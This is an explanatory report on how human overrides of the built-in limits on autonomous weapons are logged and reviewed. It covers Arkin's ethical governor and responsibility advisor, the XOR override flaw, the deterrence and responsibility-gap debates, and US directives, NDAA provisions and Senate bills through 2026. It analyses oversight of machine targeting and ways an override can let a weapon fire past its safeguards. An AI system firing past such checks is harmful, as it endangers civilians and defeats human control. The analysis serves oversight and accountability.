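# Logging and reviewing overrides of the limits on autonomous weapons

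## Limits on autonomous weapons and what it means to override them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can find and attack a target without a further human decision. Its builders and the commander who deploys it can set limits on it. For example, it may have to stay inside a marked area, keep clear of listed hospitals, or break off after forty minutes. Its software can hold fire whenever an attack would break one of these limits. But the software can be wrong, because its map may be out of date or the limit may suit most cases but not the current one. Some designs therefore let a human override the limit. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who worked out the first such design, required the system to log each override and immediately report it to people who will review it.

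An override log changes little if nobody reads it, and reviewers may not learn much if they have only the operator's own account.

### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

Much of the public debate uses definitions from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has already selected, though it may track and rank those targets, time the shot, and steer itself through the last seconds of flight on its own. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a weapon that is free to search for any member of a class, such as all tanks of a certain model,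 counts as autonomous.

The line between targets chosen by a person and targets chosen by the weapon blurs fairly easily. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is doubtful that any person selected the tanks they hit. At that point, a limit such as "attack only the selected formation" no longer has a clear meaning for the software to apply.

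A weapon can be autonomous even when people set limits on it. A UN body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), has spent years working on a shared description of these weapons. Its working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), treats a weapon as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the target parameters beforehand. Most of the weapons relevant here act alone within limits that people chose.

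The Department of Defense treats operator-supervised systems as a subset of autonomous weapons, in which a person can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Academic writers describe this person as "on the loop", and a person who must approve the target first as "in the loop". The same weapon can be operated either way. Anduril, the American maker of the Altius drones, has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call to attack or abort. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one. On that account, human approval depends partly on procedure, which is easier to change than the drone itself.

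Software that only recommends targets is a separate case because it does not fire weapons. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used to produce tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes operators who spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, with a reported error rate of 10 per cent. The figures come from press interviews with unnamed Israeli officers, and the Israeli military has disputed the account. If the figures are roughly right, a human made every decision, but most of those decisions left very little for anyone to review.

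It is unsettled whether such software belongs under the rules for autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole software-run "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon's position in June 2026 was that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* also reports that in April officials approved an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The term "override" fits software that recommends targets only loosely. An officer who strikes a building that the software had marked as protected has done something close to an override, but nothing in the software blocked the strike.

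### The law of war and the people who apply it

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the states party to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, but they did not agree to negotiate a legally binding one (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Autonomous weapons are therefore governed by the general law of war, also called international humanitarian law. For attacks, this law consists essentially of three rules, which states wrote out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified that protocol, but its diplomats accept the three rules and, according to the Lieber Institute, argue that these already require human judgement where it is needed.

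Distinction is the duty to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. This is difficult because an object's status can change. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. A target description given to a weapon in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. The ICRC therefore wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

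Under proportionality, commanders may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Compliance depends on what a commander could reasonably expect at the time, so the result alone does not prove that an attack was lawful or unlawful under this rule. Reviewers therefore have to reconstruct what the people involved knew.

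The last rule, precautions, requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians. They must check that the target is what they think it is and choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to them. If it becomes apparent that the target is protected, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive, they must call off the attack.

Software can instantly compare a position with a list of protected sites, but it is much harder to write a program that weighs the danger to a family in a house against the military value of the radio on its roof. The limits engineers can build are therefore usually cruder than the law they stand for. A ban on firing within 300 metres of a clinic will block some lawful attacks but will not stop an unlawful one 400 metres away. That crudeness is the best argument for letting humans override the limits, and it also means that an override does not prove wrongdoing.

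Soldiers must also follow rules of engagement, which are orders that state when and how a force may use its weapons. These are often stricter than the law of war, for reasons of policy or diplomacy. For example, the law might permit a strike on a bridge while the rules of engagement reserve that decision to a general. A captain who strikes the bridge without the general's approval has disobeyed orders, though he may not have committed a war crime.

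Orders pass down the chain of command from political leaders through successive commanders to the person at the console, and reports go back up it. Commanders answer for their own decisions. They can also be liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew of, or had reason to know of, and failed to prevent or punish. Delegates in the UN talks have tried to apply these principles to autonomous weapons. The draft before them in March 2026 included the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines and referred to a chain of human command and control. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots commented on that draft in *Box V* (2026).

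A military legal adviser often works alongside the commander. States bound by the 1977 protocol must make these lawyers available to commanders. The adviser gives an opinion on whether a planned attack is lawful, but the commander makes the decision.

### Constraints and overrides

A constraint is a limit that people build into a weapon system to forbid the use of force or set conditions on it. The ICRC (2026), in a paper urging states to regulate these weapons, lists the main things such limits can govern: the types of target, the geographic scope, the duration, the situations and the scale of use. US policy already constrains time and place. Under that policy, a weapon must be able to complete its attack within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing.

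An override is a human act that sets aside the result a system's constraints would otherwise produce in a particular case. Suppose a drone has orders to attack rocket launchers inside a box on the map, and its software has a list of protected sites.

A permissive override lets the weapon fire when the system would otherwise have blocked it. For example, a drone detects a launcher beside a clinic and holds fire because the clinic is on its no-strike list. The operator has learned that the staff and patients left a week ago, and authorises the attack.

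A restrictive override stops the weapon when the system would otherwise have fired. For example, a drone matches a truck to its description of a launcher and begins its attack, but the operator sees farm workers climbing onto the truck and aborts.

Official documents usually use "override" in the restrictive sense. The Department of Defense refers to operators who can "override operation of the weapon system", and the surrounding definitions concern people who intervene to end an attack. Those definitions have no name for a permissive override, but the provision for more operator input could allow one. When a weapon reaches the edge of its permitted area and requests input, the operator may tell it to continue. A mistaken permissive override kills someone whom the constraint would have protected, while a mistaken abort may let an enemy escape or, in a defensive system, lead to deaths among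 the force's own people.

Constraint changes and waivers are easy to confuse with overrides. A constraint change is an edit to the limit itself, made before or during a mission. For example, if the operator redraws the map so that the clinic is no longer on the protected list, the system will no longer treat it as off limits. A log that captured only overrides would miss this edit. A waiver is an official decision to excuse a weapon programme from a required approval step, sometimes made years before anyone fires the weapon.

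An override changes what the weapon will do, but it cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. If patients are still in a clinic and the harm to them would be excessive, the attack is unlawful whatever the rank of the operator who authorises it. A superior's order generally does not excuse a subordinate who carries out a plainly unlawful attack. An attack can also be a crime even if it meets every constraint in the software.

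### Oversight before, during and after use

People can oversee an autonomous weapon at three times. The first is before use, when engineers test it and lawyers review it. States bound by the 1977 protocol must examine whether a new weapon would break international law, and US policy separately requires a legal review and realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. At this stage, people can establish that a constraint works, for instance that a drone holds fire near a listed clinic, but they cannot anticipate every clinic the drone might encounter.

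During use, a person can approve an attack or stop it. This is the only oversight that can still save the people in the path of a particular weapon, and it needs time, attention and a working connection. The Lavender figures suggest that a high volume of targets quickly exhausts a reviewer's attention. Jamming can also cut the connection. The V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can operate without radio control and can reportedly select and attack targets by itself. Once the link to a weapon is lost, nobody can override it, either to allow an attack or to stop one, and only its constraints still limit what it does.

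Afterwards, people can examine what happened if the system kept a record. This stage may get less planning than the other stages. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects in work published in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is tiny, some of the projects were at an early stage, and continuous monitoring is broader than the review of overrides. Still, a team that has not settled whether its project will be monitored is unlikely to have worked out how to review overrides.

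### What review after the fact is meant to do

Review of overrides has four purposes, and each depends on something different.

Logging and reviewing overrides is meant to deter bad ones. An operator who expects to explain an override to someone who wasn't there may think again before firing. This depends on operators believing both that reviewers will notice and that consequences will follow. It can also deter justified overrides, if operators start avoiding them because of the trouble they bring.

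Review should also detect the bad overrides that happen anyway, so the reviewer needs enough information to tell a justified override from an unjustified one. If the record holds only the reason the operator typed in, an honest mistake and a well-phrased excuse will look alike.

Logging and reviewing overrides is also meant to assign responsibility for an attack by establishing who authorised it, on what information and under whose orders. Several people may have been involved, and without a record each can blame another or the machine.

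Finally, review should lead to improvements in the limits, the training or the equipment. If operators keep overriding the same limit and reviewers keep finding them right, the limit is probably badly drawn. If operators keep misreading the same display, they need better training or a better display. Finding these problems requires candour from the people involved, which can conflict with assigning responsibility, because people who fear punishment have reason to say less.

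These four purposes are the standard for judging the evidence on review, from armed forces and other fields. A review system may meet one and fail another. It might, for example, reliably identify the person responsible while operators keep making the same mistake. Review cannot undo a death, so it can protect people from being killed by a wrongful override only by deterring the operator beforehand or by correcting the fault after an earlier case.

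## The first design for logging and reporting overrides

Ronald Arkin developed his design at the Georgia Institute of Technology in a three-year project that began with a proposal to the US Army Research Office in 2006. The grant was $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM. He aimed to build software that would hold a robotic weapon to the law of war and its rules of engagement. Arkin described the design in full in a 117-page technical report in 2007. Schneier (2008) reprinted part of the report's conclusion in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. In it, Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

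Two pieces of software in the scheme matter for overrides. The ethical governor blocks attacks, and the responsibility advisor shows people what they are about to authorise, prompts them to accept responsibility for it, and handles overrides.

### How the governor decides

The governor sits between the program that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It checks each proposed use of force against two kinds of constraint. Forbidding constraints describe attacks that the law of war or the rules of engagement prohibit, and obligating constraints describe targets that the mission's orders require the weapon to attack.

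*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a ban on attacks near cultural property. In the software, the ban applies if the weapon has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

The governor first checks that the weapon has identified the target with enough certainty. It then goes through the forbidding constraints, and blocks the attack if any of them matches. If none matches, the weapon still cannot fire unless at least one obligating constraint matches. Finally, the governor searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every combination would do too much harm for the target's military value, it blocks the attack. The outcome is a true-or-false variable, Permission-To-Fire.

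Under these rules, the weapon will not attack without orders, even if the attack would be lawful. So "false" can mean that the target is next to a mosque, that the identification is too uncertain, or that the mission orders don't cover this sort of target. An operator who overrides the governor in the first case may be committing a war crime, while in the last he may only be exceeding his orders. A reviewer who learned only that the governor had returned "false" could not tell which case it was.

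Arkin's team ran the governor in a simulated scenario loosely based on a real event. A drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The control program proposes to fire. The governor treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocks the attack and shows the human commander the reason.

### The truth table

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, define an override as a reversal of Permission-To-Fire. They combine the governor's setting with the operator's input using "exclusive or" (XOR), a logical operation that gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

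Final value = governor's setting XOR operator's override

| Row | Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | False | False | The weapon cannot fire |
| 2 | False | True | True | The weapon can fire although the governor blocked it |
| 3 | True | False | True | The weapon can fire, as its orders require |
| 4 | True | True | False | The weapon cannot fire although the governor allowed it |

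Row 1 describes the funeral case if the operator does nothing. The governor has set the variable to false, nobody has reversed it, and the drone flies on. Row 2 describes a permissive override, in which the operator overrides the governor and the drone can attack the soldiers in the cemetery.

Now suppose the same soldiers are standing in an open field inside the attack zone. No ban applies and the orders cover them, so the governor sets the variable to true. In row 3 the operator leaves it set to true, and the drone can attack without further human decision. In row 4 the operator sees a school bus pull up beside the soldiers and stops the attack with a restrictive override of the governor.

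The operator's input is the same in rows 2 and 4. It reverses the governor's setting, so its effect depends on what that setting is at that instant. The governor recalculates the setting each time the control program proposes an action. Suppose the operator overrides to protect the school bus and leaves the override on. The soldiers then walk from the field into the cemetery, and the governor changes its setting to false. Because false XOR true is true, the override that the operator used to stop an attack now permits the weapon to fire into the cemetery.

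This is a flaw in the formula, and a working system could avoid it. Arkin and colleagues also describe the operator as setting Permission-To-Fire directly to false, which would not flip in this way. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the restrictive override was like "a big red button" marked "don't shoot", and such a button should have the same effect every time it is pressed. The simplest repair is to give the operator separate "permit" and "stop" inputs, and let the weapon fire only if the stop input is off and either the governor or the permit input allows it. The formula also affects the override record, because a log that noted only "override: true" would not show whether the operator had allowed the weapon to fire or stopped it from firing.

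### From a blocked attack to a report

The permissive override, which Arkin and colleagues describe across several passages, starts with a screen that lists every forbidding constraint the attack would violate. For each constraint, the screen explains in plain text the software's basis for applying it and gives any relevant expert opinion on similar cases. The operator can keep asking for more detail, down to the text of the law. The operator must then acknowledge and tick off each violation separately, so a strike near both a hospital and a mosque would need two ticks.

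The override also requires coded approvals from two people, ideally the operator and his or her immediate superior. Arkin and colleagues adapted this from an existing safety rule for unmanned weapons. The system must receive two independent, validated messages in the right order from two different authorised sources, and neither message may originate on the platform that launches the weapon.

Once the system accepts the override, it logs the event in a message and immediately sends that message out for review. The weapon doesn't wait for a reply. The software continues to check for violations, and if it finds any when the operator is about to fire, it shows a warning and requires a second pull of the trigger. According to Arkin and colleagues, the weapon is by then an extension of the people who overrode it rather than an autonomous robot, and those people must accept all responsibility for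 what it does.

A restrictive override requires almost none of this. One person can make it instantly from the console, with no explanation required first. Arkin and colleagues compare it to an emergency stop. They want the operator to see which mission orders the override neglects, but without delaying the stop. They also don't mention an automatic report in this case. The asymmetry makes sense if the main danger is a wrongful killing, though a force that reported only permissive overrides would learn less about how often its weapons would have attacked the wrong targets.

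The procedure leaves some large gaps. Ticking off a constraint removes it, but Arkin and colleagues don't say whether the removal lasts for one shot or for the rest of the mission. If it lasts for the rest of the mission, the operator has in effect made a constraint change. They also don't specify what the log message should contain, when the review must be done, or what standard to use in judging the override.

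They also name different recipients in different places. In one passage the message goes to legal counsel, "both within the U.S. military and to International Authorities", without specifying which international authorities. In another it goes to "higher authorities", who will review whether the override was appropriate. In his interview with Communications of the ACM, Arkin mentioned only military lawyers. A military lawyer can give an opinion on the attack, a senior commander can discipline the operator, and an international body could review the case from outside the chain of command. The choice of recipient would probably affect the review's result more than anything in the software.

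Review also plays a part in the scheme's "ethical adaptor", which keeps a running score that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, although they stress that the robot feels nothing. After each strike, the software compares the civilian harm it can observe with the harm it predicted. If the actual harm is worse by more than a set margin, the score rises, and it cannot fall during the mission unless an operator intervenes. As the score rises, the software disables the most destructive weapons first. At the maximum, it disables all of them until an after-action review has taken place, which gives the review some force of its own. Operators may be able to override this lockout too, but only if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review.

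### The deterrence argument

Arkin and colleagues expected the report to influence the operator before anyone read it. They wrote that it would "certainly" help make the decision well considered, because the operator would know that people in authority were about to learn of potentially illegal force. Arkin was less sure in Communications of the ACM, where he said the message would "hopefully" discourage illegal attacks.

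Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The operator knows that a permissive override will send a report at once.
2. The operator expects someone to read the report and to act on it if the attack was unlawful.
3. The operator fears those consequences enough for them to matter in the middle of a fight.
4. An operator with this fear examines the case for the attack more carefully.

If all four hold, operators will make permissive overrides with more care and should make fewer unlawful ones.

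The only premise engineers can secure is that operators know about the report, which they can do through interface design and training. The armed force decides whether anyone reads the reports and acts on them, and operators will soon find out if nobody does. The remaining premises are psychological, and fear might deter operators from justified overrides as well as unjustified ones. Arkin and colleagues give no evidence on this, though psychologists have run experiments on how accountability affects decisions.

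The argument also assumes that the operator is the one who needs deterring, but the operator's superior, who ideally holds the second key, may have ordered the attack. If senior commanders also want the attack, a report to "higher authorities" will deter nobody, and only a recipient outside the chain of command could have much effect. *I'm afraid I can't do that*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is sceptical that such forces would adopt weapons that can refuse orders at all. It argues that armies want weapons that extend their will, and that a military that intends to break the law won't want a machine that rigidly obeys it. An override would make such a weapon easier for an army to accept, but it would also give a lawless army a way round the refusal.

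### Why allow permissive overrides at all?

It is odd to build in a way of breaking constraints that encode the law of war. Arkin and colleagues justify it by drawing on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer distinguishes four attitudes to the laws of war: people may ignore them whenever that seems useful, let them erode slowly because their own cause feels so urgent, obey them whatever the consequences, or obey them until faced with an "imminent catastrophe" and override them only then.

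Arkin and colleagues want the machine always to obey, but they would potentially allow humans, and only humans, to override the law in the face of catastrophe. An earlier writer, Perri 6, had assumed that machines might themselves set aside their rules of engagement in certain emergencies. Arkin and colleagues distrust that idea because it leaves unclear who would be responsible. Walzer holds that in an emergency the rights of the people attacked are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden", and that whoever overrides them has to bear the guilt. The ticks, the two keys and the report fit this view fairly well because they make particular people responsible for the decision.

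But Walzer's argument covers very few of the situations in which an operator might want an override. When the empty clinic is still on the drone's no-strike list, for example, no catastrophe is imminent, and an operator who overrides the list is correcting an outdated fact and may not be breaking the law. Arkin and colleagues' procedure treats this override like a deliberate violation of the laws of war, but their justification applies only to the violation. Reviewers would need to separate the two, because showing that the list was outdated takes different evidence from showing that it was necessary to break the law.

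Arkin and colleagues doubted permissive overrides. They say the operation is generally not recommended and that "it may be wise to omit it entirely from the design". Without it, an operator could never use an override to violate the law of war, and the system could "only err on the side of not firing". But nobody could correct the governor in the field when it wrongly blocked an attack, even if soldiers' lives depended on it. How serious this drawback is depends on how often the governor is wrong, which nobody could have known in 2009.

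### What the team tested

The 2009 prototype covered the part of the responsibility advisor that operates before a mission. A user enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and the software checks these against a server standing in for a military network. The user picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved, reads its obligations one at a time, and then reads any prohibitions that have changed since the training date. The user accepts responsibility by typing their name.

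Arkin and colleagues ran what they called a feasibility experiment on this prototype. An experimenter played a naive user trying to log in and carry out a mission. One of the two scenarios was the gathering in the cemetery, based on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the other, based on video footage, a helicopter crew fires on three men planting a bomb, kills two, and is told to kill the third, who is wounded.

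In the cemetery scenario, the advisor correctly displayed an obligation to fire on targets and the ban on firing at targets near cultural property. In the helicopter scenario, it correctly displayed the user's obligations concerning prisoners and the laws of war. Nobody overrode a constraint during the experiment, which did not test the two-person authorisation, the log, the report or the review. The only user was an experimenter playing a part, so the experiment also could not show whether the advice changes what people do.

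Arkin and colleagues said that further experiments were under way to test whether people who used the advisor followed the law of war and the rules of engagement more closely than those who did not. No results seem to have followed. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army Research Office, Arkin (2009) wrote that the team had "prototyped and demonstrated" the advisor. He listed papers and demonstration videos but no user study of it. The publication list on the Mobile Robot Lab's page of the same name has none either. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that it was normal to hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback", and that he did not know whether the Department of Defense would use the architecture. The deterrence argument was thus still untested when the project ended.

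### The responsibility gap and other objections

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known objection to autonomous weapons in this period. He argues that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Neither the programmers nor the officer who sent the aircraft chose this, and Sparrow thinks it makes little sense to hold a machine responsible. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame anyone else. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Requiring humans to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects battles to become too fast for humans to stay involved.

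Arkin and colleagues reply that armed forces already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx ship-defence gun, and that people do not generally consider these unethical. They add that Sparrow overlooks the possibility of building legal limits into the machine. Their main answer is the responsibility advisor, which makes people explicitly accept responsibility at each step.

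This answer works well for permissive overrides. Two identifiable people saw the warnings and released the weapon, so there is no responsibility gap. It is weaker for row 3 of the truth table, in which the governor allows an attack, nobody intervenes, and the attack turns out to be an atrocity. The advisor can then provide only the name that someone typed before the mission. Sparrow asked who could justly be blamed, and a signature does not settle whether it is fair to blame the signer for an atrocity they could neither foresee nor control. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, defend the signature by proposing that a person could accept responsibility in advance, even without any other causal link to what the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. That would guarantee that someone answers for the deaths, but it is just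 only if consent makes such blame fair.

Sparrow took a more qualified position in *Robots and respect*, a later review of the debate. He still thought that using autonomous weapons against infantry or insurgents in cities was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But he found that none of the criticisms he had considered up to that point ruled out using them in some constrained roles against certain kinds of targets.

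Andreas Matthias had raised a related problem about machines that learn. If a machine keeps changing its own behaviour, its operator cannot in principle predict what it will do, and it is unjust to blame people for what they cannot sufficiently control. Arkin and colleagues answer that their constraints are explicit rules that a person can read and correct. Any changes the software learns must wait until the mission is over, and the operator must see them before the next one. That deals with the rules but not with the facts they are applied to. The governor can apply the rule about cultural landmarks only if some other program has recognised the target and the landmark. If that program learned to recognise them from examples, Matthias's problem applies to it. Arkin and colleagues assume that machines will eventually identify targets accurately enough, and concede that in most situations this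 was beyond the technology of the time.

The computer scientist William Fleischman rejects the whole project. In *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (2015), he calls the governor an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes research on these weapons look legitimate. His earlier paper, *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, argued that the governor was also impossible to build, because combat changes too quickly and a program that captured all of moral reasoning would need a complete description of every relevant fact.

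Arkin gives a partial answer in a passage of his 2009 book that Fleischman quotes. He says that the robot only has to apply rules that humans have already written, not work out what is moral. This is a considerably easier task, but rules written in advance will sometimes fit the situation badly, and operators will want an override in those cases. There will therefore be more overrides to review if a good governor is harder to build.

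Fleischman also doubts that anyone will answer for the failures, because so many people work on a large software project that it may be impossible to say who caused a fault. Arkin and colleagues would make the people who write each constraint, and those who translate it into code, accept responsibility for it before the weapon enters service. That would at least identify who is responsible for each constraint, though a fault can also come from the way several sound constraints interact.

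Finally, Fleischman quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that human criticism of a machine may be ineffective "until long after it is relevant". In Arkin's design, the weapon sends its report immediately, but the people who receive it need time to work out what happened, and the weapon can fire in the meantime.

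## What laws and military policies now require to be recorded and reported

In Arkin's design, the system sends a report as soon as two people release a weapon that its software has blocked. None of the published US rules on autonomous weapons requires an immediate report like this. They deal mostly with whether a weapon may enter service, and the reports they require cover whole weapon programmes and go to Congress weeks or months later. Bills before the Senate would require records of individual attacks. Those records might be detailed enough to review an override, but the bills would not require anyone to report it immediately.

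### The Pentagon's directive

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the source of the definitions given earlier. This internal order binds the armed forces, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

The directive's closest equivalent to a logging rule is a requirement that designers use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This implies some logging, because an auditor needs a record of what a weapon did. But the directive does not specify which events to log, how long to keep the data or who should read it. A weapon that stored its sensor images and calculations, but not who pressed which button, would arguably comply.

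The directive also provides for collecting data after a weapon has passed its first operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees realistic weapons testing, directs this work and sets standards for monitoring weapons in service. Staff do this mainly for engineering purposes, and are supposed to check that software changes have not weakened a safety feature and whether new surroundings call for new tests. Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must also verify that a monitoring regime will detect changes in how the weapon is used that could contribute to failures. A good monitoring team would want to know if operators in one region were overriding the same constraint ten times a day, but the directive does not require the team to find out.

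Much of this monitoring is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which the directive defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A permissive override fits that category badly because the operator does intend the strike. Suppose an operator overrides the no-strike list, fires at a launcher beside an occupied clinic, and by luck kills only the launcher's crew. Nothing in the directive would bring that decision to a reviewer's attention, because the software worked and the missile hit its intended target.

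A separate Pentagon directive on the law of war, number 2311.01, requires troops to report suspected violations promptly. That duty would cover an override that looked like a war crime, but it begins only when someone suspects a violation. An operator who has just convinced himself that a strike is justified is unlikely to suspect one. Arkin's software would send its report whether or not the operator suspected a violation.

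### Waivers for urgent need

Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from a partly different group of three before they enter service. In cases of "urgent military need", any of these four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews.

A waiver covers only this senior review, so the directive's separate requirements for testing, legal review and auditable design still apply. But the senior reviewers confirm that a monitoring regime is in place, so a weapon can reach troops under a waiver without anyone at that level having checked for one. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver may last.

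Many weapons never need a waiver because they are exempt from the review. These include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. Pentagon acquisition guidance must require officials to document that a weapon is exempt, which they should do before development and again before fielding. These records could help an auditor find out why a weapon was not reviewed, but they contain nothing about what operators did with it.

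### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has added reporting duties through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the main ones. Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons. Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

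The 2026 act extended this to waivers. Section 1061, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Secretary to notify the committees in writing within 30 days after issuing a waiver. The notice must give the rationale, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but can include a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the yearly report.

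Section 1061 also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by replacing the current one. But if a new directive abolished the senior review, there would be no review to waive, and the committees would have to rely on the notice about the change itself.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe section 1061 as the latest of several provisions through which Congress has tried to see how the Pentagon applies or modifies the directive. All of these provisions concern decisions made in offices. If the Deputy Secretary waived the review of a new drone on 1 March, the Pentagon would have to notify the committees by 31 March. If operators overrode the drone's no-strike list five times between those dates, none of the provisions would require the Pentagon to report it. An urgently needed weapon could also see combat within that month, before the committees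 hear of the waiver.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to issue it (until 3 September) and required him to review it every year. No replacement seems to have appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Outsiders can't be sure, because the notice that section 251 requires goes to the committees, not the public.

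The memorandum would allow a stronger logging rule. It calls for controllable AI, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It also states that commanders remain accountable for keeping the use of AI within the Constitution and civil liberties law. A Pentagon drafter could base a requirement for override records on either passage. But the memorandum also criticizes earlier administrations for imposing "undue bureaucracy", which a drafter could just as well take as a reason to cut paperwork.

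It also orders a policy on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and a classified annex. Some reporting rules may therefore be secret.

The most exact reporting duty in the memorandum itself concerns contracts. Agencies must generally drop suppliers that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head who grants an exception must personally report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. This duty is more definite than an operator's duty to report overriding a no-strike list.

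Another passage requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. For example, a supplier could not quietly tighten a drone's limits through a software update. The passage does not cover changes the armed forces make themselves.

The revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets, which officials approved in April 2026, raises the same problem of secrecy. According to NDTV, a new chapter says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Readers outside government therefore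 cannot check whether it requires any record of human intervention. Such a record would matter a great deal under the arrangement the doctrine anticipates, in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, because if the human never intervened, a log of their screen and inputs might be the only evidence that anyone had been watching.

### What the Senate bills would add

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026. The bill would require weapons that use AI to choose, recommend or attack targets to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions. The records must be "sufficiently detailed to enable post-engagement review of compliance". They would contain much of what an override record needs, including what the system decided, the data it used and what the operator did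 in response, but the bill does not require the operator's reason to be recorded.

The bill would require senior officials to verify, before a weapon enters service, that its interface provides "secure logging to enable traceability". It does not define a secure log. It also exempts mostly the same weapons from senior review as the current directive, so a semi-autonomous drone would have to keep records, but no senior official would have to confirm that they were protected from tampering.

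The bill would require prior approval for something close to a permissive override. A "designated commander" would have to conduct an independent review before the weapon used force against previously unauthorised targets or materially expanded its area. This commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, and may be far from the console. In Arkin's scheme, the second key ideally belongs to the operator's immediate superior, who is more likely to know the situation but also to share the operator's mistake.

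The list of actions that need this review includes those "contravening applicable law", even though another section of the bill forbids any use of AI that breaks the law. Presumably the commander is supposed to stop such actions, but the clause could be misread as letting the commander approve them.

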